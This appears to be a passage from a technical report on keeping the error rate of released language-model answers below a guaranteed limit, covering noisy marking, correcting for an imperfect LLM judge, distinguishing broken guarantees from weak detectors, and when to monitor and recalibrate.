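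Random mistakes in marking answers right or wrong usually don't break a limit on released errors, because they make the error rate look higher than it is. Suppose 7% of released answers are wrong, and the marks are reversed for a random 10% of answers. The apparent error rate is then 15.6%, because far more right answers are marked wrong than wrong answers are marked right. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10% of the marks, the share of Qwen's answers that were released fell from 85% to 8.5%, and the error rate never exceeded the limit. The single-database check was dangerous because its mistakes were not random and often favored the model.

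Marking answers by comparing query results or word overlap can also make a particular score look better at detecting wrong answers than it is. Liu and colleagues grouped repeated answers by whether their queries returned the same results, using either one database or many. For all four models, all four scores based on these groups had a higher AUROC when the same check was also used to mark the answers. For XiYanSQL, grouping with many databases appeared to improve AUROC by 8.3 percentage points when that check marked the answers, but by only 1.5 points when experts marked them.

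### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Many developers use a language model to mark answers because human marking is slow and expensive. If they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for it. Let h be the share of wrong answers that the judge marks wrong, g the share of right answers that it marks wrong, and r the true error rate. Then

$$\text{error rate according to the judge} = g + (h-g)\,r$$

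If a judge catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 1% of right ones, the measured error rate is 10% when the true rate is 13%. The same measured rate would correspond to a true rate of 5.9% if the judge caught 90% of wrong answers but rejected 5% of right ones.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate h and g from a small set of answers that people have also marked. They then test whether a model's error rate is below a limit, allowing for uncertainty in both estimates. Suppose people mark 500 answers and find 50 wrong, and the judge marks another 10,000. With a 10% limit, 95% confidence and the second judge above, the model passes if the judge marks fewer than 11.7% of its answers wrong. That cut-off corresponds to a true error rate of 7.9%. With the 500 human marks alone and the same kind of approximation, the cut-off would be 7.8%.

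The 10,000 automatic marks therefore add almost nothing with this judge. If the judge rejected only 1% of right answers instead of 5%, the cut-off would rise to 8.8%. Right answers are so common that even a small uncertainty in g has a large effect.

The paper describes this as a strict guarantee for any sample size, but its theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. The experiments cover toxic and unsafe text, not factual questions. The method also tests a model's overall error rate and doesn't choose a detector's threshold. A developer could use it to check the released answers at a threshold fixed in advance, but would have to estimate h and g on released answers, because the wrong answers that get past a detector may be the most convincing, and a judge may miss more of them.

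### Telling a broken guarantee from a weak detector

A guarantee is broken if one of its conditions fails and the error rate exceeds the guaranteed limit as a result. Fixing this requires new calibration data or better labels of which answers are correct. A weak detector can be useless even when its guarantee holds, and fixing that requires a better score.

After the switch to the reasoning prompt, 20.3% of the answers Qwen released under the old threshold were wrong, so the guarantee no longer held. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then released only 36% of Qwen's answers. More calibration data might raise that share a little, but a large improvement would need a more accurate model or a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

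Comparing scores under the same limit makes a weak score easy to spot. On the science questions with the original prompt, a threshold on the probability of Qwen's chosen option released 85% of answers, while a linear probe released 5%. Both had about the same chance of exceeding the limit.

A guarantee with 95% confidence can also fail because of an unlucky calibration set. A fresh sample of marked answers can reveal the failure, but not whether bad luck or a change in the questions caused it.

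### What to monitor and when to recalibrate

A developer can spot some warning signs without marked answers by tracking the share of answers flagged, the distribution of scores, and the mix of topics, languages and users. This tracking would have picked up the change caused by the step-by-step prompt, when the share of withheld answers rose from 13% to 33%. Another warning sign is that a classifier can easily tell new questions from calibration questions. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues note that existing conformal methods often fail to identify outlying questions, and that error rates then have no upper limit.

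A serious failure can occur without these signs. If a new model version repeats its wrong answers more consistently, semantic entropy falls and the detector raises fewer flags, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard.

The most direct check is to mark a random sample of released answers. Suppose the limit on their error rate is 5% and someone marks 300 of them each month. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the sample would contain 22 or more wrong answers a little less than 5% of the time, so 22 is a reasonable alarm level. An alarm set there would detect a rise to 10% about 95% of the time, but a rise to 7% less than half the time. Small groups need their own samples because their errors barely change the overall rate.

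When people check the answers that the detector flags, they can measure how many flags are false alarms. But these answers alone make a poor calibration set, because they all have high scores.

A developer should recalibrate after any change to the model, the prompt, the sampling settings or the way the score is computed. Salem and colleagues also recommend recalibrating after a change in numerical precision. In their tests, the error rate stayed within the limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but they recalibrated each time, so the results don't show that a threshold set at one precision would work at another.

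Recalibration can take fairly little data. They moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to the science questions and varied the number of marked science questions available.

| Marked questions from the new test | Released using only new questions | Released using old and new together |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

With 100 or more new questions, adding the old ones made the system withhold more answers, because the old questions, from MMLU-Pro, were harder. Easier old questions could have made the threshold too loose. When only the model has changed, the developer can put the old questions to the new model and mark its answers against the existing reference answers, which takes much less work than collecting new questions.
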